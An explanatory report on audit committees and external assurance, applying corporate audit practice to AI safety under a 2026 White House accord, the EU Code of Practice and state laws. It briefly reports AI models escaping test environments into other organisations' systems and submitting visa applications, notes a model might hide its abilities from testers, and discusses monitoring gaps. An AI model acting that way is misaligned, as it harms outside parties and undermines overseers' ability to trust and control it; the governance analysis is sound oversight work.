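# Audit committees and external assurance for AI safety

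## What audit committees, auditors and assurance engagements are

An audit committee is a small group of a company's directors, none of them managers, who oversee its financial reporting, its internal checks and the outside firm that audits its accounts. In external assurance, an independent practitioner, such as that audit firm, tests a claim that a company makes about itself and gives a written conclusion to the people who have to rely on it. Both practices developed around company finances, but in September 2026 six AI companies endorsed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to use much the same arrangement for the dangers of AI systems.

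Shareholders own a public company but managers run it, and only the managers know what stock is in the warehouse, which customers have stopped paying, and how much of last quarter's profit depended on an optimistic estimate. Lenders, employees and the public know even less than the shareholders. Managers may also have reasons to make the company's finances look better than they are. In *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets, said that markets press managers for short-term results and that pay linked to the share price can add to this pressure. Shareholders can't check the managers' account from the annual report alone, so an auditor who doesn't work for the managers has to inspect the business, and someone other than the managers has to choose the auditor.

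A company might require two people to sign for any invoice above $10,000 before it pays. This rule is a control, a procedure that should prevent or detect errors and wrongdoing. The second signatory might notice a mistyped amount, and a clerk who wants to pay a friend's firm for work it never did would need an accomplice. But shareholders can't tell whether the rule exists, or whether employees still follow it when the treasurer is away.

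### From McKesson & Robbins to Sarbanes-Oxley

The SEC began to encourage audit committees in 1940, after a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Its president, Frank Donald Coster, was Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud, and three of his brothers worked with him under false names. Together they invented a foreign trade in crude drugs. On paper, Canadian suppliers sold goods to McKesson and kept them in their own warehouses, an agent resold the goods, and a Montreal bank handled the money. All of these firms were fictitious or fronts, and the invoices came from the conspirators. According to the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), its investigators concluded that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets on the company's 1937 balance sheet did not exist.

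Price, Waterhouse & Co. had audited Coster's businesses for 14 years. Every year Coster or the comptroller appointed the firm by letter. The directors, with rare exceptions, had no part in arranging the audit and did not know what the letters said. This was normal practice at the time, but the SEC thought it too weak to secure the independence investors needed. It recommended, but did not require, that directors who were not officers of the company form a committee to nominate the auditor and settle the details of the work, and that shareholders then elect the auditor at their annual meeting.

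Its other main finding was that the auditors had substantially followed the procedures their profession then treated as mandatory, yet had failed to detect that more than a fifth of the assets on the balance sheet were fictitious. They had compared documents with other documents, and the documents agreed. The SEC blamed a lack of vigilance and curiosity, but it also blamed the procedures, which did not require auditors to inspect the stock or write to customers to confirm that they owed the money. The profession made both steps normal soon afterwards. A two-signature rule would not have helped much, because the assistant treasurer was one of Coster's brothers.

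Committees spread slowly over the next sixty years, mostly by persuasion. In 1972 the SEC recommended that companies set up committees of outside directors, and during that decade the stock exchanges began to write audit committees into their listing rules. The energy company Enron collapsed at the end of 2001, after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had signed off accounts that hid much of its debt. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002. The Act required listed companies to have an independent audit committee and placed auditors under a regulator.

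That regulator is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which describes itself as a nonprofit corporation that Congress established to oversee the audits of public companies (PCAOB, 2025). It writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can discipline them. The SEC oversees the PCAOB and has used its power over the board's budget and membership. According to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, the commission removed four of the board's five members and made deep cuts to members' pay. The board is still operating, and Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports a new strategic plan that runs to 2030. The 2027 budget is slightly below the $362.1 million for 2026. A public body therefore checks the private auditors, but how strictly it does so depends partly on who runs the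 SEC.

### What an audit committee must do

Congress regulates audit committees indirectly, through the stock exchanges. It ordered the SEC to make a rule, and that rule (10A-3, adopted in 2003) forbids exchanges to list any company whose audit committee doesn't meet the rule's requirements, so the penalty for not complying is losing the listing.

The rule first requires committee members to be independent. A member may not take any consulting, advisory or similar fee from the company beyond ordinary pay as a director. The ban also covers indirect payments, such as those made to a spouse or a child at home, or to a law firm, bank or consultancy that advises the company and in which the member is a partner. A member also may not be an affiliate of the company, which roughly means someone who controls it or whom it controls. The rule does not treat a person as controlling the company if they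 hold no more than 10% of the voting shares and are not an executive officer. These tests don't cover every relationship. For instance, a director whose bank only lends to the company passes them, and the SEC left such relationships to the exchanges' own listing standards.

The committee itself also appoints the audit firm, sets its pay, decides whether to keep it and oversees its work. The firm reports directly to the committee. These rules address the problem with Coster's letters, but they became compulsory only 63 years later.

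The committee must also set up a channel for complaints about accounting and auditing, and employees must be able to use it confidentially and anonymously. For example, if the finance director tells a clerk to add a second signature to a payment without looking at the invoice, the clerk can write to the committee instead of the director's deputy. The committee may then hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay them what the committee considers appropriate.

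The exchanges write these duties into their own rules. Securities Law Blog's *Drill Down On NASDAQ Audit Committee Requirements* (2019) explains that an executive officer of a Nasdaq-listed company who becomes aware of a material breach must promptly notify the exchange. None of these requirements bind a company without a listing, so a private company can adopt all of them or only those that suit it.

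The committee's work has spread well beyond the accounts. *Oversight in the AI Era*, by Parker, Berlin and Brown of PwC (which sells audits), describes committees that oversee internal controls, internal and external audit, compliance with laws and company policies, usually risk management, and often cybersecurity. Only 12% of S&P 500 companies have a separate risk committee on the board, so there is often no other specialist committee to take such matters. AI is a partial exception so far. In PwC's 2024 survey of directors, 57% said the full board had primary oversight of emerging technology such as AI, and 17% said the audit committee had it.

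Section 404(b) of Sarbanes-Oxley also requires the outside auditor of a larger listed company to give an opinion on the company's internal control over financial reporting, which includes controls such as the two-signature rule. The SEC wants to narrow this requirement. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* describes a May 2026 plan under which about 81% of reporting companies would be exempt, though together they account for only 6.5% of the market's public float, the value of shares in outside hands. A company would also need 60 months of public reporting before the requirement could apply to it, up from 12 months today, so even a very large company would be exempt for its first five years after going public. The proposal was not yet final in early November, when Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026) compared the current and proposed thresholds.

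### The parts of an assurance engagement

An audit of accounts is one kind of assurance. Practitioners also examine greenhouse gas figures, for example, or the controls at a firm that runs other companies' payrolls. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the general international standard for these other engagements, ISAE 3000. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2015) contains its text.

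An assurance engagement has three parties. The responsible party, here the managers who run the payments department, answers for the thing being examined. The practitioner examines it. The intended users are the people who will rely on the result, perhaps shareholders or a bank considering a loan. The standard allows the responsible party itself to hire the practitioner.

The subject matter is what the practitioner examines, in this case the approval of payments during 2026. The practitioner judges it against criteria, here the company's written rule that two authorised people sign before any payment above $10,000 leaves the bank. Usually the managers apply the criteria themselves and make a statement ("every payment above $10,000 in 2026 carried two signatures"), which the practitioner then tests. This is an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, it is the practitioner who applies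 the criteria.

Evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. Even a hundred confirmations from the finance director are weak evidence, and bank records that the practitioner gets directly from the bank are better. When two sources disagree, or one looks doubtful, the practitioner has to decide what further checks would resolve the problem. At the end of the engagement, the practitioner writes a report concluding whether the managers' statement is free from material misstatement, meaning an error or omission large enough to matter to the users. One late signature on an $11,000 invoice probably isn't material, but a missing signature on a $4 million transfer probably is.

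Before accepting the work, the standard requires a practitioner to establish that suitable criteria exist, that the intended users will be able to see them, and that the necessary evidence is likely to be obtainable. If these conditions aren't met and the client won't fix them, the practitioner must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. The same applies if the client restricts the work so much that the practitioner could not expect to reach a conclusion. Consulting does not count as assurance. If a firm helps to write the two-signature rule, outsiders cannot rely on its advice as a finding that the rule works.

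A practitioner need not be an accountant, but has to meet ethical and quality-control requirements at least as demanding as those for accountants. The partner in charge needs skill in assurance and enough knowledge of the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. Outside experts can fill gaps in that knowledge. An accounting firm would probably need several for a subject like AI, though it needs none for payments. The IAASB (2026) has amended its standards on the use of outside experts, and the changes apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

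### Reasonable and limited assurance

Practitioners offer two levels of assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the payments carried two signatures in all material respects." In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words the conclusion negatively, such as "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the managers' statement is materially wrong."

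Neither limited nor reasonable assurance is defined as a percentage. Limited assurance should at least raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential", which leaves a great deal to professional judgment. For limited assurance, the practitioner identifies the areas where a misstatement is likely and carries out some procedures there. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner systematically assesses the risks of misstatement, studies the internal controls behind the managers' statement, and has to do more than ask the staff in charge whether those controls are in place.

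If a practitioner finds three unsigned payments during a limited assurance engagement, they must investigate until it is clear either that the payments probably don't undermine the statement or that they do. But a limited review has fewer chances to find such payments in the first place. Someone who reads only the headline "an independent firm reviewed our controls" can't tell whether the review was light or thorough.

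### Testing design and testing operation

A control can fail because the rule is bad or because people ignore it, and auditors use separate tests for the two.

To test the design, the auditor assumes that everyone follows the rule and looks for ways it could still fail. For example, a manager might split a $15,000 invoice into two of $7,500, one person might hold both log-ins, or the second signatory might see only a number on a screen instead of the invoice. The auditor also checks that the company has put the rule into use, perhaps by following a single payment from invoice to bank. Both checks describe the control at one point in time.

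To test a control's operation, the auditor checks whether it worked throughout a period. If the company made 3,000 large payments in 2026, the auditor might draw 40 from across the year and check that each has signatures from two authorised people, dated before the money left. A list of payments supplied by the payments department may omit those that somebody wants to hide, so a careful auditor builds the list from the bank's records.

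Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who gives reasonable assurance must test whether relevant controls operate effectively in two situations: when their risk assessment assumes that the controls work, and when no other procedure can produce enough evidence. Reports on service companies such as payroll processors distinguish between the design of controls and their operation. A "type 1" report covers the design at a given date, and a "type 2" report also covers operation over a period. Readers should check the type first, because a type 1 report contains no evidence about whether people followed the controls in practice.

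A procedure can pass both tests and still fail to prevent theft. If two signatories agree to steal from the company, every payment in the sample will carry two genuine signatures on time. The auditor will correctly confirm that the company followed its procedure, but that is a different task from catching a wrongdoer. ISAE 3000 does require the practitioner to ask the managers whether they know of any actual or suspected intentional misstatement.

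### The three lines model

Most checking inside a large company happens long before an outsider arrives. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, promotes the three lines model, which is the usual way to describe this checking.

The first line is the operating teams, who do the work and are responsible for its risks. In the payments department, they collect the two signatures. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who help write the rule, choose the $10,000 threshold, watch for exceptions and follow up with the people responsible. They normally answer to management. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two. Its staff might sample the payments themselves, or find that the compliance team's monthly exceptions report has left out a subsidiary since March.

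Internal audit is distinctive because its findings go directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes such a unit, which should have unrestricted access to the company's information. Internal auditing dates from the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Its main advantage over an outside auditor is that it is there all year and can investigate a problem in any part of the company. Its drawback is that internal auditors are usually paid by the company they examine, which raises doubts about their independence. A company can hire an outside firm to do some or all of the job, and Gomez and colleagues expect that to ease those doubts but make sensitive information somewhat less secure.

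The external auditor is outside all three lines but uses them. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner must find out whether the company has an internal audit function and, if so, what it has found. If internal audit reports eleven large payments with only one signature, for example, the report goes to the audit committee, whose members can question the finance director, hire a lawyer and make sure the external auditor knows. The external auditor then has good reason to take a larger sample, and perhaps to qualify the conclusion that the bank or the shareholders will read. Neither internal nor external auditors can stop a payment themselves. Only a manager can do that, or a board willing to overrule the manager.

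Frontier AI companies, which train and deploy the most capable general-purpose AI models, may soon adopt these arrangements for safety. Their nearest equivalent to the two-signature rule is the safety framework, a company's own published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models.

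## What AI companies have promised and what the law requires

Frontier AI companies write their own safety frameworks and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, still do much of their own model testing. On 29 September 2026, six companies promised President Trump that they would also let in an outside auditor. They made the promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text.

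Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Later government statements list SpaceX instead of xAI, because SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD came to the meeting but didn't sign.

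Several AI models had recently entered computer systems without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* recounts that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. The Accord concentrates on this kind of misbehaviour by models. Its four layers of "controls and audits" don't mention misconduct by people, such as an employee who hides a bad test result.

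### The four layers of the Accord

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the layers at length. Each has a rough counterpart in financial reporting.

**Internal controls.** Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. Companies must also ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The financial counterpart is internal control over financial reporting, such as requiring two signatures for payments. An AI company's control might be a program that reads each command an AI agent issues during a test and blocks any attempt to log in to an outside machine.

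Under the Accord, an internal team has to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems. Its job most resembles internal audit, but includes work that compliance staff do in the three lines model. Internal auditors report faults, recommend repairs and later check that managers have made them. If they made the repairs themselves, they would be checking their own work the following year. The Accord doesn't specify which role the team has, or whether it must be separate from the engineers who run the controls.

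An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended." The counterpart is the audit firm, but the job is narrower than it first appears. If a company's monitoring program is set to scan 5% of agent sessions and the auditor finds that it did so all year, the control is operating as intended, even though a model could be hacking something in the other 95%. An auditor would notice this weakness by also testing the control's design.

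The Accord calls for "robust" controls, but not for anyone outside the company to judge whether they are robust. On this reading, the outsider carries out a compliance review rather than an adequacy review. A more generous reading is that, because the controls are meant to stop models from hacking, an evaluator who got a model past them could fairly report that they weren't operating as intended. Companies can choose either reading. They can also choose between an auditor, who would mostly examine records, and an evaluator, who would mostly test the safeguards by attacking them.

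**An independent board committee** oversees the teams that run the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. It resembles an audit committee, which Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia must already have because their shares trade on an exchange. OpenAI's board has had a safety and security committee since 2024.

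However, the Accord's committee has fewer powers than the SEC gave audit committees in 2003. The four layers don't give it the power to appoint the outside auditor, set the auditor's fee or hire its own lawyers, and they don't provide a confidential channel for employees' complaints. Managers could choose the safety auditor and negotiate the contract, much as Philip Musica did at McKesson & Robbins, and the committee would still receive the report. There is also no test of independence comparable to the SEC's ban on consulting fees.

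### What the text leaves open

The wording doesn't make clear how firmly the companies have bound themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's summary describes the layers as things companies "should" do, which sounds like advice. But the signatories go further in the closing lines, writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires these steps. They also say it may make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations as the technology develops.

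For now the Accord has no legal force of its own. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interpreted the Accord as a shift towards a lighter approach than an order Trump gave in June, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release.

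The larger gap for an auditor is the lack of criteria. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the audited companies will also write the rules for their audits. Business Standard points out that the Accord doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The Accord also doesn't say how often assessments should happen, or whether their conclusions should carry reasonable or limited assurance. One company could hire a large team for six months while another paid for a week of interviews, and both could truthfully say that an independent auditor had assessed their controls.

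Another problem is that the Accord names only the board committee as a reader of the report. Zuckerberg wrote after the signing that the audits and reviews should give people more confidence in the technology, but most people won't see the results unless a company decides to publish them.

### The deadlines set in December

The Accord originally had no timetable. The White House published one on 3 December 2026, when government officials met the six companies. Stan (2026) lists five commitments in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews its compliance with the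 Accord.

The companies' promises remain voluntary and differ in strength. The companies "committed" to having the minimum standards in place but said only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet, according to the statement as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The dates are also in an awkward order, because companies have to hire the auditor up to a month before they need to have the standards that the auditor would presumably test against. ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria to exist before a practitioner accepts the work. The auditor could use the company's existing safety framework as the criteria, if it is specific enough, or could start with a consulting job and help the company write its standards. But an auditor who had helped write the standards would later have an interest in finding that they worked.

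The board committee's first meeting has the same deadline as the minimum standards, so some directors may have to review compliance with rules that are only a few days old. They may also have nothing from the auditor to read because, as Stan notes, auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. At best, an auditor hired in late December could report by the end of January on how the controls are designed. Testing whether the controls operate reliably takes longer, because they first have to run for a while.

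The auditor's role is also somewhat unclear. In September, the companies agreed that an outsider would assess their controls. In December, the White House said that the companies would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety." This could mean that the internal team alone would monitor safety, or that the auditor would too. Monitoring is the internal team's job in Stan's table of the commitments, but the auditor's in the article's headline.

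Assessing controls and monitoring models are different jobs. Someone who monitors model safety watches what models do continuously and raises the alarm when, for example, one tries to break into a server. Someone who assesses controls might later take 40 of the year's alarms, check that an engineer investigated each one promptly, and test whether the system misses break-ins. Monitoring can catch model misbehaviour in time to stop it, which an annual assessment can't do. But an outside firm that did the monitoring would become one of the company's controls, and the company would then need a different firm to assess it. The September wording is more careful, and it is probably what the companies think they have agreed to. Someone who read only the December statement might expect an outside firm to be watching the models all the time.

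### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. As head of the SEC from 2017 to 2020, Clayton oversaw the PCAOB, which regulates auditors. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that he cited finance as a precedent for AI, pointing to how the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out risk models with the industry.

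The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, undersecretary of defense for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The window closes on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the deadline for the board committees to meet, so unless Trump extends it, the task force will have little time to look at what the companies have done.

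Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on implementing the Accord. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* also describes three committees. Michael's handles reporting and response, Kupor's critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's law enforcement and responsibility. Michael is to develop a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and similar problems. The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability."

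The task force's leaders have warned that they will not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The group also had no role in enforcing the Accord when Trump announced it.

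Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing by AI companies. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and it has long treated companies' broken privacy promises as deception. It might be able to treat broken promises about safety audits the same way, particularly if a company had advertised the audits to customers. But the Accord is vague about most of what an auditor would do, which makes its promises harder to break.

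### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. For the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", a company must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do these things. A Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 provides that detail, and its chapter on safety and security is closer to the corporate audit model than the Accord is.

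Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the Code. A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies, while one that stays out has to show this some other way. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but a year later it promised the White House that it would have an external auditor and a board committee, both of which have counterparts in the Code.

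The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, oversees how the company manages the risk. Executives own the risk and manage it. Other senior staff, perhaps under a chief risk officer, support and monitor the executives. Someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance to the board. This is almost exactly the three lines model, with a board committee above it.

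The assurance must cover whether the company's processes are adequate as well as whether staff follow them. Signatories must have internal assurance, but they need external assurance only "as appropriate", which gives them a lot of discretion. At least once a year, the company must also assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework, and report any departures and the reasons for them. It sends the result to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

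The Code is firmer about technical testing. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company may skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators (for example, with a public call open for 20 working days) and couldn't find any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company sends any reports from the outside evaluators to the AI Office with its own safety report on the model.

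Under the Act, the Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so, rather than rely on the evaluator the company chose. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market.

### State laws and the federal proposal

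California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the Accord, and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company approaches internal governance and the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

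SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to outside assessment but doesn't require an audit. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a yearly independent audit, and an earlier draft of SB 53 would have done so from 2030. The law does ban materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

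SB 53 does more than the Accord to address misconduct by people. Large developers must give employees who work on safety an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations of the law. The company must update the employee monthly on its response and share the reports with its officers and directors quarterly. This channel is much like the one for complaints that every listed company's audit committee must run. An employee who knew about a hidden test result could report it this way without waiting for an auditor to find it.

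As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the Accord's deadline for hiring auditors. Companies will have to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the companies. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

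California adopted a separate auditing law in 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, is still a proposal. The table compares the Accord with the EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with the audit of a listed company's accounts as a reference point.

| Arrangement and status in December 2026 | Who audits or evaluates | Against what | Who reads the report | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
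| Audit of a listed company's accounts (in force) | Audit firm that the audit committee appoints | Public accounting standards | Shareholders, lenders and the public | The auditor qualifies its opinion; regulators can act; the company can lose its listing |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Auditor or evaluator that the company hires | Whether controls operate as intended; shared standards still to come | Board committee | The committee is to ensure repairs; no stated penalty |
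| EU Code of Practice (voluntary way to comply with a binding Act) | Internal audit; outside evaluators for most new models; outside assurance "as appropriate" | The Code and the company's own framework, including its adequacy | Board and AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million under the Act; possible withdrawal of the model |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | No compulsory auditor; the company describes its use of third parties | The company's own published framework | The public sees the company's disclosures | Up to $1 million per violation |
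| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect 1 January 2027) | No compulsory auditor | The company's own published framework | The public and the new state office see the company's disclosures | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion under European law and $3 million, or about half an hour's revenue, for a repeat violation under New York law.

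## The case for the corporate audit model

Fines of that size are unlikely to deter a large AI company, but supporters of the corporate audit model expect more from the pressure it puts on directors. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, and other officials think outside audits and direct reporting to boards can rival government oversight because of their consequences under securities law. In a CNBC interview on 12 October 2026, Kupor suggested that independent auditors could report to boards while the government kept the power to verify compliance and take enforcement action. He also pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

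Directors have a legal duty to oversee the company, and an auditor's report makes it harder for them to claim in court that they never heard about a broken safeguard. A director who read the report and did nothing risks breaching that duty, although American courts seldom hold directors liable for poor oversight. Investors might also sue if the company kept telling them that the safeguard worked.

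### From a written control to a repair

For the corporate audit model to work, a company has to write down a control, an independent auditor has to test it and report any fault in writing, the board has to read the report, and managers have to fix the fault. Gomez and colleagues include a hypothetical audit finding that shows how this process might work at an AI company.

Suppose a company requires its security team to find the cause of every confirmed case of misuse, such as a customer getting a model to write malware. The rule has to be specific enough for two people to agree on whether the team followed it. A statement such as "We take misuse seriously" would give an auditor nothing to check. The team also has to keep records as it works, because an auditor who arrives in December can't watch an investigation that took place in March. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress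 still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

The auditor then picks some of the year's cases and asks for the conversations behind them. In this hypothetical example, the company's ordinary retention schedule had deleted them before anyone investigated. To discover this, the auditor needs access to the logs, enough technical knowledge to see what is missing, and no stake in the result. According to an analysis of the Accord in the National Law Review, management shouldn't be the only party that decides whether its own controls work.

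In the written finding, the auditor rates the problem as a medium risk and explains that misuse is more likely to recur if the company can't reconstruct what happened and learn from it. The auditor recommends keeping the logs of flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days, and records management's response, a deadline and the team responsible. The directors have to see the finding in roughly the auditor's words. If an executive first rewrites it as "opportunities to improve log management", the directors can still claim they didn't know about the problem.

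Directors who read the finding must understand why it matters and have the courage to press the executives. After the deadline, somebody must also pull the log of a flagged session from two months earlier, because otherwise the board has only management's word that the problem is gone.

A weak audit can reverse the effect on directors. If the auditor reports no problems without ever seeing the logs, the directors have a better excuse than they would with no audit.

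Kupor doesn't want the government to depend entirely on this process. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he told CNBC. Jay Clayton, the task force's chair, said on 17 October that Americans want the government to be the "cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*).

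The Justice Department now has an AI task force whose jobs include developing guidance on evaluating compliance measures, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. American prosecutors already consider the quality of a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it. A company could therefore benefit from a good audit record even if no law required the audit.

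### The research case for internal audit

Researchers had proposed much of this structure for AI companies before the White House took it up. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applied the three lines model to them, with research leads and product managers as the first line. One benefit would be exposing risks that nobody manages because two teams each assume the other is doing it. Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, thought an outside auditor should add to this work but couldn't replace it, because outsiders may lack context and companies may not want to show them sensitive research.

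In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisations followed the three lines model, but Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit by itself is somewhat better. Some studies link it to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Another surveyed 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany and found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units, though the sample was small and the study measured perceived rather than actual risk. Schuett acknowledges that the case for the model at AI companies therefore rests mostly on plausibility.

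*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes the fuller argument. Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they want to hear. A head of internal audit can tell the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is.

Schuett gives several reasons why a company's board might doubt tests showing that a new model can't help anyone build a weapon. The company may not have tested for the relevant ability, or laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The testers may be the people who built the model and want to release it. The model could also be hiding what it can do. An internal auditor could ask which tests other companies run, challenge a convenient interpretation of the results, or bring in specialists to look for deception.

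Several safety frameworks commit the company to pause development if its safeguards are too weak for a model's abilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggests that internal auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether people are taking the commitment seriously or treating it as a formality.

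He also proposes internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer sees worrying behaviour in a model, and the research lead threatens to dismiss the engineer for speaking up. Testing the model wouldn't reveal this misconduct. An internal auditor could take the complaint to the board without sensitive information leaving the company.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Some directors reportedly felt he had withheld information from them. Altman returned within days, and most of those directors left. Schuett uses the episode to show how much can depend on what a board knows, though he doesn't claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, takes it as evidence that a board's formal powers achieve little by themselves. He writes in *Trump just explained why an AI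 agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that "what binds is a procedure that someone outside inspects."

### A design for an AI company's internal audit

Gomez and colleagues describe such a unit's yearly work. A chief audit executive would lead the unit, report to the board and propose a plan for the board to approve. The plan would be organized by risk rather than by department. For the risk that an outsider uses a model for a major cyberattack, for instance, the auditors would trace how the attack could happen and list the controls at each step. These include the tests that should reveal the model's hacking ability, the filters that should block dangerous answers, the monitoring after release and the decision to release the model. Their sample plan allots 100 days of work to the hacking tests, 100 to the filters and 80 to the company's response to incidents.

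AI safety audits can be divided into three levels. Model audits check whether the model's tests and filters are reliable. Audits of the surrounding systems cover matters such as monitoring, staff access to unreleased models, and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Governance audits examine who decides on a release and what they know when they decide. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay current longest.

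A governance audit can also miss the real problem. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but attackers stole personal data through a known flaw it had failed to patch. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend work at all three levels.

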